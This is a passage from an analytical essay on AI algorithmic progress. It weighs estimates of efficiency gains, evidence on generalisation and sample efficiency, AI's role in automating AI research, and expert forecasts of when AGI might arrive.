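The largest models in these experiments used roughly $2\times10^{17}$ FLOP, about a millionth of what Gundlach and colleagues take as the frontier in 2025. Estimates at larger scales depend on the difference between two slopes. In the revision, they varied the measured difference by 25% in either direction, holding the results at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed. The total for 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860, and the upper end exceeds the 22,000 they set out to explain.

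The comparison may also understate LSTM performance, because the field spent years learning how to scale up transformers properly and hardly anyone has made the same effort for LSTMs. Better settings could narrow the gap. Still, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the measured gain across the range of slopes tested, so the conclusion that a few ideas dominate is much more reliable than any particular estimate of the total gain.

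Other work suggests that scale matters even more than they allowed. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage of mixture of experts grew with compute, reaching about 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP in one and 20-fold at $10^{20}$ FLOP in the other. The studies disagree about the size of the advantage, but neither supports a constant factor of two.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already asked whether restricting access to powerful chips would stop progress, or whether developers could make up for the chips with better algorithms. They divided innovations into those that help mainly with a lot of compute and those that help at any scale. If most of the gain from better algorithms depends on compute, a developer without many chips also loses much of that gain. Their experiments put the newer way of representing word order at a factor of about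 1.7, where Gundlach and colleagues found 1.44. A gap of that size between two careful tests suggests that all these numbers are imprecise.

### Better data counted as better algorithms

Ho and colleagues couldn't distinguish better algorithms from better training text, because either would lower the error for a given amount of compute. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argued that much of the apparent algorithmic progress came from better data, though he said he was relying on experience and had no detailed evidence.

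In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared the contributions of training text and model recipes to pretraining progress. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text. They trained small models on combinations of these and tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. At $10^{19}$ FLOP, the newest text was worth a factor of 12 over the oldest, while the newest recipe was worth a factor of only 3.7. Every recipe was a transformer, so the comparison leaves out the gain from the transformer itself, the biggest idea of the period.

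The joint improvement was about 1.57 times a year, or a factor of 15 over the six years. Multiplying the separately measured improvements of 12 and 3.7 would give 44. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the product of improvements measured one at a time is larger than the gain from using them together.

Better data may matter less in the largest models. Patel and Han note that a small model has little capacity to waste on bad text, while a large one can absorb almost everything, and Forethought cites a study in which filtering became harmful with enough compute. Small tests can therefore overstate the benefit of better data, just as they understate that of the transformer. Still, the result gives some support to the view that the field has had few ideas and many new datasets.

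### Sixteen to sixty times a year

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, published a far higher estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match a level of ability that an earlier model has already reached. The analysis combines estimates of the training compute of models from 2023 to 2025 with their scores on an index of many tests. For each score, MIRI's researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them.

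The median slope of these lines is a 16-fold fall in compute a year. An average weighted by the researcher's own judgement is about 60-fold a year, or a halving every two months. The researcher expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

In the discussion of the post, one commenter accepted that the training compute needed to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of 16 to 26 each year, but thought that this overstated algorithmic progress. The commenter argued that developers are more likely to have tuned later models to the benchmarks, that some test questions may leak into the training text, and that newer models get more training in reasoning. The reply to the last point was that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, as the transformer was, although models that reason at length use more compute for each answer and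 the estimate counts only training.

Another problem is that a latecomer can train a small model on the answers of a large one. The small model's training compute then leaves out most of the compute that produced its abilities. The estimate is therefore useful for judging how quickly competitors can copy a discovery, but almost irrelevant to how soon somebody will make one. It is also closer to the older work than it looks, since even 60-fold a year is within the 90% range that Ho and colleagues published.

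### Byrnes on the history of LLMs

Byrnes read the same evidence as support for his view that a new kind of AI will arrive suddenly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, he argues that the transformer was a very important idea, and that all later improvements to the core learning algorithm, apart from the Chinchilla correction, add up to perhaps a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the progress to sources such as better data, tricks that let a model read longer documents, and engineering that makes full use of the chips.

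Byrnes's figure is far below that of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was worth about a factor of four a year. Byrnes says that anything close to that rate would imply at least a 3,000-fold gain over seven years, which he doesn't believe. He suspects that companies count some improvements twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their capacity that it uses drops from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then get it back to 60%. If they record this as a 1.5-fold gain from algorithms, and the company also reports the full capacity of the new chips, the same gain is counted under both algorithms and hardware. Byrnes admits that he has no experience of training LLMs and feels odd about correcting Amodei.

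Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and seven years later nanochat cost $73, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes suggests that this could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from learning algorithms and 2.5 from engineering. He chose these factors to be plausible and didn't measure them, but they show that a very large fall in cost needn't involve any large idea.

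A reader of the first version of Byrnes's post objected that it leaves out too much. Training on human ratings and on reasoning lets a small model match a much larger one that had neither, so these methods can also count as savings in compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth up to a tenfold increase in compute for the first stage of training. Multiplying that by Byrnes's factor of 10 would give a factor of up to 100 since 2018.

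Byrnes cares about the number because he disagrees with Greenblatt, who expects companies to spend years running a new method in an inefficient early form. If developers usually get close to the best possible version of a method soon after they find it, that period should be short. Byrnes says the history of LLMs fits this pattern better than one in which thousands of person-years of work gradually uncover efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude, though he doesn't regard it as strong evidence.

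In image recognition, by contrast, one study re-ran 15 well-known models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months, according to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*. Epoch AI warns that the result depends on the target. Algorithms look unimportant if the target is easy, and responsible for nearly all progress if it is hard, because early models might never have reached a hard target with any affordable amount of compute. But matching AlexNet is an easy target by later standards, so the 44-fold gain is hard to attribute to the choice of target.

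The LSTM, which dates from 1997, is an even harder case for Byrnes. If the extrapolation is right, people who worked on language in 2017 were using 77 times as much compute as they needed. He could answer that the transformer was a new method rather than a better version of the old one, but if any sufficiently large improvement counts as a new method, his claim is true almost by definition. On a more neutral reading, the field refined its existing methods fairly thoroughly but went twenty years without finding a much better one.

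### A trend with no date in it

Byrnes thinks a single new algorithm could cut training compute a thousandfold compared with 2022 LLMs. The table shows how long a gain of that size would take at each estimated rate.

| Estimate | What it counts | Gain per year | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Model recipes, 2019 to 2025 | 1.24 times | 32 years |
| Byrnes | Core learning algorithm since 2018 | 1.3 times | 26 years |
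| Patel and Han | Recipes and data together | 1.57 times | 15 years |
| Ho and colleagues | All gains in text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 2.8 times | 7 years |
| MIRI, median | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 16 times | 2.5 years |
| MIRI, weighted | Catch-up, 2023 to 2025 | 60 times | 1.7 years |

None of these figures is a forecast of when the breakthrough will come. The high rates include data, copying and the growing advantage of the transformer, which dates from 2017. The low rates describe refinements to transformers, which are unlikely to turn gradually into a different way of learning. Estimating the date of the next large idea still requires counting past ones, and Gundlach and colleagues offer only two, one of which was a correction to how training compute was allocated.

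Progress in the rest of computer science has been just as uneven. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) studied more than a hundred families of algorithms, where a family is all the known ways of solving one kind of problem. Many had hardly improved since their discovery, while others had gained more from new ideas than from faster computers. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new families and improved 34% of the existing ones. Both rates fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit or because people had found the easy improvements first. Machine learning is younger and nobody has proved a comparable limit for it, so the same slowdown isn't inevitable, but this record is another reason not to assume that large ideas will keep coming at a constant rate.

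### Could a small group find it?

People with little hardware can overlook an idea that helps mainly at scale. The fitted curves for the LSTM and the transformer cross at roughly $10^{13}$ FLOP, though this figure is rough because it is well below the range of the experiments. A desktop computer of 1997 performed about 100 million operations a second and would have needed more than a day to reach that point. Somebody who had invented the transformer then could have trained both networks overnight and concluded, correctly for that machine, that the new one was no improvement. The transformer's eightfold advantage appears at around $10^{15}$ FLOP, which would have taken the same computer about four months.

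By 2017 this obstacle had gone. Google's researchers trained the larger of their original transformers on eight chips in three and a half days, a run that many university departments could have afforded. At 2025 prices, $10^{20}$ FLOP costs about $70. Hardware still limits small groups, but the amount of compute they can afford keeps rising, and they are now excluded only from ideas that show no advantage until budgets are far larger.

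A small group can also measure how quickly a method improves with scale. Gundlach and colleagues detected the difference in slope between LSTMs and transformers with very small models, and their final experiments took three days on eight older data-centre chips. Somebody who tests a new method at five small sizes and sees its error fall faster than the transformer's has good reason to ask for a bigger computer, even if the new method loses at every size. Most researchers compare methods at a single size, where a well-tuned old method usually has the advantage. They would need to test several sizes to see the slope, and it may still change at larger ones.

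Forethought argues that scale-dependent ideas become easier to notice as training runs grow, because even a clumsy version beats the best existing method. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2026, a badly built one would still have been perhaps 100 times better than an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times. On this view, growth in compute shortens both the wait for a discovery and the time needed to develop it, and a halt in that growth would delay both.

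A late discovery would also have a larger immediate effect. In Forethought's example, an idea that gives a 3x gain today might give a 100x gain if found later, when budgets are larger. People who expect a long wait therefore have more reason to worry about a sudden arrival, because the computers that could use the idea would already be running.

Byrnes expects a method that needs very little compute, and most of this reasoning fails for such a method. A group with ten chips could find it and immediately see how well it worked. The experiments can't be used to estimate how likely this is, because they only compare networks that learn by backpropagation, and nobody can measure how a method that doesn't exist yet scales with compute.

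A common measure of algorithmic progress might hide the value of a breakthrough. Ho and colleagues and Gundlach and colleagues both score a method by how well it predicts the next piece of text. People are worse at this than small language models, although they learn a trade from far fewer examples. A program that learned as people do could therefore come last in such comparisons. Its inventors would have to show its value another way, such as by measuring how little practice it needed to learn a new job.

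## What current AI systems show

LLMs already predict text better than people do, so if their design still lacks a basic idea about learning, the effects must show up in other abilities. Researchers who expect another breakthrough usually point to three. Continual learning means gaining lasting skills after training has ended, as a new employee does in the first months of a job. An LLM can consult notes or the conversation so far, but its weights stay fixed while people use it. Sample efficiency means learning from few examples. Generalisation beyond the training distribution means coping with situations unlike those in the training data.

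Current AI systems now do much of the engineering at AI companies, so they might also help somebody find the method that leads to AGI, even if LLMs can't become AGI themselves.

### Sutskever's diagnosis and LeCun's

Ilya Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, considers generalisation the most fundamental problem. In a November 2025 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people." He described a model that introduces a second bug when asked to fix the first, then brings back the first when the user points out the second. Yet such models do very well on hard programming tests. Sutskever compares them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. He thinks a student who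 also does very well after only 100 hours of practice will probably have the better career.

Evolution may have given people a head start in learning. Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision and movement, which animals have needed for hundreds of millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. People learn these robustly too, so he concludes that they "might just have better machine learning, period." The argument is good but not conclusive, because people may do mathematics with abilities that evolved for something else.

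He thinks people also benefit from a value function, a running sense of how well things are going. In the usual training on reasoning, a model may take thousands of steps and learn nothing until a checker grades the final answer. A chess player who loses a piece, by contrast, knows at once that something went wrong. But he says a value function would only speed up training, and that developers could get the same results more slowly without one. That makes it an improvement within a known method. He has opinions about the missing principle but won't discuss them in public, so outsiders can't judge how close he is to finding it.

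Yann LeCun criticizes both what current models predict and what they learn from. His 2022 paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes a system that learns a world model, an internal model of how its surroundings change and respond to actions. The system would predict an abstract summary of the next moment, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf in a video. It would plan by trying out actions in this model before taking them. LeCun thinks text contains too little of the information needed to learn such a model. In 2024 he calculated that a four-year-old has taken in about 57 times as much visual data as there is text in the training set of a large LLM.

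This calculation casts some doubt on the complaint that LLMs need far more data than people do. If children take in far more data than LLMs, their quick learning is easier to explain, and developers may mainly need video and a good way to use it. A better learning procedure is needed if children really learn from much less.

### The ARC tests

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles designed to be hard for scaled-up models. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Scores rose from about 3% in May 2025 to above 90% in 2026.

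ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, consists of small interactive games without instructions. The player has to experiment to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. People can solve all the games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, published the latest results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

| Date | Model | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
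| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's features | 99.9% |

A harness is the software that shows a model the game and passes the model's moves back to it. The standard harness is the same for every company, so its score is the one to compare with other models' scores. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed to manage what information is available to the model during a long session.

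Anyone who said in 2025 that systems built on LLMs could never work out an unfamiliar rule from a handful of examples was wrong. As far as outsiders know, the companies did it with more of the reinforcement learning that began with o1 and with better engineering. (They don't publish their methods in full, so one of these models could contain a new idea that nobody outside has heard of.)

The results don't refute Sutskever, though. He suspects that companies, without quite meaning to, design training tasks that resemble the published tests. Keeping the test problems secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but developers can still train it on thousands of similar puzzles, which makes it like the student with 10,000 hours of practice. The early scores on ARC-AGI-3 fit his view well. By March 2026 models had improved enormously on ARC-AGI-2, but hardly any of that skill carried over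 to the games in ARC-AGI-3. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), models now need only months to master tests that were meant to stay hard for years. A high score on one test is therefore weak evidence of how models will do on the next.

The same model's scores differed by 37 points between the two harnesses, so much of what looked like an inability to learn during a game was a problem of record-keeping. Better record-keeping may not be enough for continual learning in a job, because months of experience produce a much longer record than a game does.

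Suppose someone was 70% sure that AGI needs a breakthrough. She thought models had a 30% chance of mastering ARC-AGI-3 within six months if she was right, and 60% if she was wrong. If she accepts the higher score, her confidence should fall to 54%. Two more equally strong surprises would lower it to 23%. Results like these should therefore change people's minds gradually, and someone who never lowers her estimate after such a result isn't using the tests as evidence.

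### How much of the data gap is real

A 12-year-old has heard perhaps 100 million words, while an LLM trains on tens of trillions of word fragments, over 100,000 times as many. DeepMind's AlphaStar learned the video game StarCraft II from about 18 years of human games followed by 13,300 years of play against itself. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that such comparisons are mostly unfair and known methods could close much of the remaining gap.

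People bring a lot of knowledge to a new task. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a simple platform game by disguising objects such as ladders and monsters. Players took more than twenty minutes to finish, up from less than two, and explored almost at random. A program that starts from random weights begins every game without knowledge of such cues. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours, by contrast, has already spent about 18 years learning how objects and people move.

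The post also recalculates LeCun's comparison using lower estimates of what the optic nerve carries and a larger collection of text. It finds that by age 12, a child has received about 15 times as much information through the eyes as a leading LLM's training text contains. Steven Byrnes objected in the comments that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual, yet people born blind are just as intelligent as sighted people. Children evidently don't need all that visual data to become good learners. The objection applies equally to LeCun's original comparison.

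Another proposed explanation is size. The brain has around 150 trillion connections, about 15 times as many as the rumoured number of weights in one of the largest models, and larger networks need less data to reach the same error. We can check how much less with the Chinchilla formula, as Besiroglu and colleagues corrected it in 2024. For a model with $N$ weights trained on $D$ word fragments, the prediction error is

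$$L=1.82+\frac{482}{N^{0.348}}+\frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

If a model with ten trillion weights is trained on 40 trillion fragments of text, a model 15 times larger could reach the same error with about 40% of that text, and even an infinitely large one would need a quarter of it. Size therefore explains very little of a 100,000-fold gap in language. It could matter much more for driving. Tesla's on-board computer has room for about 32 billion weights, and if the same formula held for driving, a network as large as the brain could match one that size with about a hundredth of the data.

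The best evidence that better methods can learn from less data comes from programs that learn a world model and practise inside it. Dreamer 4 (2025) learned from 2,500 hours of recorded Minecraft play and then trained entirely in its own simulation of the game. It was the first program to obtain diamonds, a task with many steps, without playing the real game during training. It also outperformed earlier systems that had used 100 times as much data. EfficientZero V2 (2024) played a set of 26 Atari games for the equivalent of two hours each and averaged 2.43 times the human score, but it beat people in only 15 of them. In *Private Eye*, where rewards are rare and players must explore, it scored about 100 points against 70,000 for a person.

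Neither result clearly needed a new paradigm. *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) had already passed the average human score on the same Atari test, largely by enlarging the networks in a known method.

Developers can also get more out of a fixed amount of text. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a language model on patterns from simple artificial rules, which required it to work out each rule from context. After training on about 160 million fragments of this data, the model learned real text 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast as one trained from scratch. The artificial data worked better than ten times as much ordinary web text used the same way. Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write new documents related to those it already had. Training on these gave up to about 60% of the benefit of 20 times as much original text. These gains are useful but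 tiny compared with a factor of 100,000.

Byrnes doesn't think practice in a simulation should count as learning from little data, because people don't play millions of games of chess in their heads. He also proposes a fairer comparison than the one between a teenager and a fleet of cars. A general learning program would spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then get 30 hours of driving practice. He says no known algorithm could then drive as well as a person, and that companies would have used one if it existed.

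The post agrees that a few algorithmic ideas are missing, but doesn't expect them to look exotic. It gives a 60% chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. If that means driving day and night, it is still nearly 600 times the teenager's practice, so the post narrows the gap considerably but doesn't close it. The post is more convincing against Byrnes's idea that a home graphics card would be enough, because most methods that save data do so by using more compute.

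### Learning on the job

There is less evidence on continual learning. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Epoch AI researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro play a complex board game. The models could write down what they had learned after each attempt, but they were no better after 30 attempts. Almost any person would learn something from 30 games. Newer models may do better, and the ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest that a different way of keeping notes could help a lot.

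AGI may not need human-like learning. A company could collect data on each occupation, train one model on all of it and retrain it every few months. The post on sample efficiency points out that models could need 100 times as much data as people and still automate most jobs, because once a model is trained, each additional copy needs only the compute to run it. This wouldn't work for jobs that change faster than the company can retrain the model, or where each workplace has its own unwritten customs.

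Sutskever has a different goal, a system like a very capable 15-year-old who knows little at first and goes out to learn medicine or programming. In his view, a person isn't an AGI either, because people lack most of the knowledge the term seems to require and rely on learning instead. Two researchers can therefore agree about everything current models do and still disagree about whether a breakthrough is missing, if one wants a system that can already do the jobs and the other wants one that can learn them.

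### How AI could shorten the search

AI could shorten the waiting time by doing some of the researchers' work faster, or by coming up with the idea itself. The first is easier to estimate. Suppose the median wait for one more breakthrough is 13 years at today's pace, as in the illustration with four breakthroughs. If AI speeds up a share $p$ of the work by a factor of $s$ and people do the rest as before, the wait becomes

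$$13\times\left(1-p+\frac{p}{s}\right)\text{ years}$$

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.2 years | 6.6 years |
| 90% | 2.5 years | 1.4 years |

The share of the work that AI speeds up matters much more than how fast AI does that share. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. As its Claude models wrote more of the company's code, human review of that code became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

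Sutskever gives a reason to think the share is small for a new paradigm. In the 1990s, he says, researchers had good ideas but not enough compute to show they worked. He thinks there are now more companies than ideas. He notes that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 graphics chips, which he estimates would equal about two of today's. If ideas are the bottleneck, automating the engineering won't shorten the wait much.

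For ideas that do need large experiments, the supply of chips limits how much AI can help. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Thousands of automated researchers would have to share the same chips. Economists have tried to measure how much extra labour can make up for a shortage of compute in AI research, but the results are inconclusive.

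### What the companies measured

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (full autonomy). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* defines level 3 as AI doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

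To build the index, Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). An obvious weakness is that Claude was rating its own contribution. The rise from under 1% to 26% is too steep for a modest bias to explain, but the exact level is uncertain.

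At level 5, an AI would identify a problem, decide what work it requires, develop and test a solution, and put it into use. Anthropic found no area of its work where Claude did all this alone. Level 5 is especially relevant to a breakthrough in learning algorithms because the search for a new paradigm depends on choosing the problem.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out, under human direction, well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that people still set its research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that a person had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

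Neither measure shows how much faster research is going. The news site gentic.news reports that Anthropic polled 130 research staff in March 2026 and that the median respondent estimated about a fourfold increase in output with its Mythos Preview model. But Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. The two findings are compatible if the extra output goes into less important work or has to wait for reviews and chips. People may also be poor judges of their own productivity. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, raised this problem about an earlier Anthropic report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. It also criticised that report for overlooking that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it.

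AI has improved quickly at one kind of research judgement, choosing the next step in a project that somebody has already designed. According to gentic.news, when Anthropic compared a model's choice of the next step in a research session with the human's, the model's was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a much smaller decision than choosing the project.

### Two research questions, two rejections

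Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave them to agents, which are LLMs that work through a task on their own by running programs and using tools. One question was about the personalities that LLMs adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resembles the data it was built for. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, credits for graphics chips and web access, but they couldn't look up the answers because the papers weren't public. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

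The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. But their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The human authors found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, so the agents didn't fail for lack of initial ideas. They tested their most ambitious hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, dropped them after weak results and settled for something duller. In the project on tables, the agent rejected six approaches within the first fourteen hours and never went back to look for another, although it had 110 hours left. AI reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough, and the agents mostly responded by adding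 caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

This habit would be particularly harmful in a search for a new learning algorithm, since some of the best ideas, like the transformer, look unimpressive in small tests. People make the same mistake, but a researcher who believes in an idea may keep working on it for years despite poor results. That stubbornness usually wastes time, though neural networks might have taken even longer to succeed without it.

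OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, run with different software on one of the questions, failed in similar ways, but it spent its entire budget in just over two days. Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They also couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. The result shows what AI couldn't do in mid-2026, and it could go out of date quickly because models have improved since. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in one test in 2024, AI systems could reproduce the results of only about 20% of the published papers, but they mastered the test fifteen months later.

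### Is the feedback strong enough?

Better AI can improve algorithms, and better algorithms make better AI. Cunningham and colleagues worked out when this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let $A$ be algorithmic efficiency, $\dot A$ the rate at which it improves, and $C$ the capability of AI systems. Progress accelerates by itself if

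$$\varepsilon_{\dot A,A}+\varepsilon_{\dot A,C}\,\varepsilon_{C,A}>1$$

The first term describes whether past improvements make further ones easier or harder to find. In most industries it is well below one. The second term describes the new feedback loop, and multiplies how much progress in AI speeds up algorithmic research by how much progress in algorithms improves AI. If either effect is weak, the loop is weak too.

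Cunningham and colleagues then tried to put numbers on the condition, using Epoch AI's index of capabilities. Each additional point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that the actual figure has been 9% since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, that compounds to a 2.4-fold gain instead of the fourfold gain needed. The estimate depends on the accuracy of reports about how much AI helps engineers. They also think the effect has been growing, and don't rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

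Even above the threshold, the acceleration could be temporary. Suppose the cost of training has two equal parts, and AI helps reduce only one. Even if AI eliminated that part, the total cost would fall by only half, and further progress would depend on the other part. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that takes few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, than with new architectures, which take many.

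### Faster along known lines

Nearly all of this evidence is about speeding up known lines of work. The companies' measures cover the tasks their staff do now, most of which improve LLMs. Kirgis and colleagues list other experiments in which agents beat human experts at speeding up the training of a small language model and at using weaker models to train stronger ones, but both tasks had a fixed score to improve. Cunningham and colleagues treat algorithmic efficiency as a quantity that rises smoothly, so their model can't predict when somebody will have a new idea. Kirgis and colleagues come closest to testing original research, but neither of their questions required a new way of learning.

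AI could still make a large difference to people who already have an unusual idea. A researcher outside the big companies used to need a team of engineers to test such an idea fairly. Agents can now do much of that work for a few thousand dollars, though the researcher should tell them to keep testing after the first bad result. This shortens the time from an idea to a convincing demonstration, which in the past often took decades, but it does much less to shorten the wait for the idea itself.

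The boundary between improving a known method and finding a new one isn't sharp, though. A company could give agents a score that rewards new methods, such as how quickly the error falls as a network gets larger. Gundlach and colleagues measured this for the LSTM and the transformer with little hardware, so agents could try thousands of strange designs without first judging which are promising. Such a search might well find another advance like the transformer. It would probably miss a method that predicts text badly but can learn a new job after a week of practice, unless someone had thought to score that ability instead.

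## What experts forecast, and how far to trust them

Experts can weigh all this evidence along with unpublished results and their own sense of what works. Their dates for AGI still range from about 2028 to 2200, even among those who agree that current methods lack something. The spread comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from the wording of the question, which can shift the answer by several decades.

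### Six people who think something is missing

| | Date of forecast | Forecast | What it is for | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | January 2025 | Probably 3 to 5 years | AGI | One or two breakthroughs, as he said later |
| Ilya Sutskever | November 2025 | 5 to 20 years | A system that learns as well as a person and then surpasses people | An understanding of reliable generalisation |
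| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | About 10 years | AI that can do any economically valuable task as well as a person | Several abilities, including continual learning |
| Yann LeCun | 2024 | At least 10 years, "probably much more" | Human-level AI by his own research plan | A learned world model and ways to plan with it |
| Gary Marcus | 2022 | Not before 2030 | AI that passes three of five tests, one of them cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen | Symbolic methods combined with deep learning |
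| Rodney Brooks | 2018 | Even chance by 2200 | AGI | No number given |

Sutskever gave his range in one short reply during his interview with Patel and didn't explain how he arrived at it. He expects current methods to "go some distance and then peter out," though the companies that use them could still earn a great deal. Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave his estimate on the same podcast a month earlier. Marcus's forecast is a bet he offered Elon Musk. Brooks gave his date to Martin Ford for *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews. Ford asked for the year by which there would be at least an even chance of AGI, and the 18 people who answered averaged 2099. Byrnes's 5 to 25 years is close to Sutskever's range.

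Few of the six say how many breakthroughs they expect, but the illustration with four breakthroughs in 70 years shows roughly what their dates imply. If breakthroughs come at a constant yearly rate, there is a 24% chance of one more within five years and a 4% chance of two. If they come in proportion to research effort, the chances are 86% and 65%. So Hassabis's forecast is reasonable only if many more researchers produce many more ideas, or if somebody has already had the ideas. At the constant yearly rate, ten more breakthroughs, one after another, would take until about Brooks's date. He may think that far fewer are missing and that each will take decades to develop, as in the history he reviews.

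Most of these people also gain something if others believe them. Fortune (2025) pointed out that forecasts that AGI is close help to justify the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI, and many researchers regard them as marketing. This applies to Hassabis, who runs one of the leading laboratories. Sutskever's company was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion when Meta tried to buy it. It is betting on a new idea instead of scale, so he benefits if investors believe that LLMs will stall and that the replacement is near enough to be worth funding. LeCun has the same interest because he has founded a company to build world models. Marcus has criticised deep learning for years in books and a newsletter, and Brooks has staked his reputation on scepticism about AI hype. Karpathy was running an education start-up when he gave his forecast, so he had less to gain from any particular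 date.

Some of these interests lead to earlier forecasts and others to later ones, so readers can't correct for them by moving every date the same way. Surveys are useful here because most respondents answer anonymously and have no company to promote.

### How many researchers expect a breakthrough

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, surveyed 475 people for a 2025 report on the future of the field. According to TechSpot, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. People often cite this figure as proof that the field has given up on LLMs.

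It is weaker than that, partly because of who answered. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 60% of respondents expected at least half the methods needed for human-like thinking to be symbolic, or based on explicit rules and logic. Few people at the companies that build LLMs would agree, so the sample probably leans towards older traditions in AI. The phrase "current approaches" was also ambiguous. OpenAI had introduced reinforcement learning on reasoning only months earlier, and some respondents may have taken the phrase to mean only larger models trained on more text.

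In October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked AI researchers more directly whether current methods are enough for AGI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Of the 103 who took part, 52% said AGI needs a fundamental discovery, 19% said current methods are enough, and 26% said they might be. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for.

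About 22% of the same researchers said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years, and 19% in three to five. Together these groups make up 66% of the sample, and 52% of the sample think a discovery is missing, so at least 19 of the 103 researchers must believe both that AGI needs a fundamental discovery and that it will exist within five years, if it doesn't already. The sample is very small, but it shows that not everyone who thinks AGI needs a breakthrough expects a long wait.

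### Every task or every occupation

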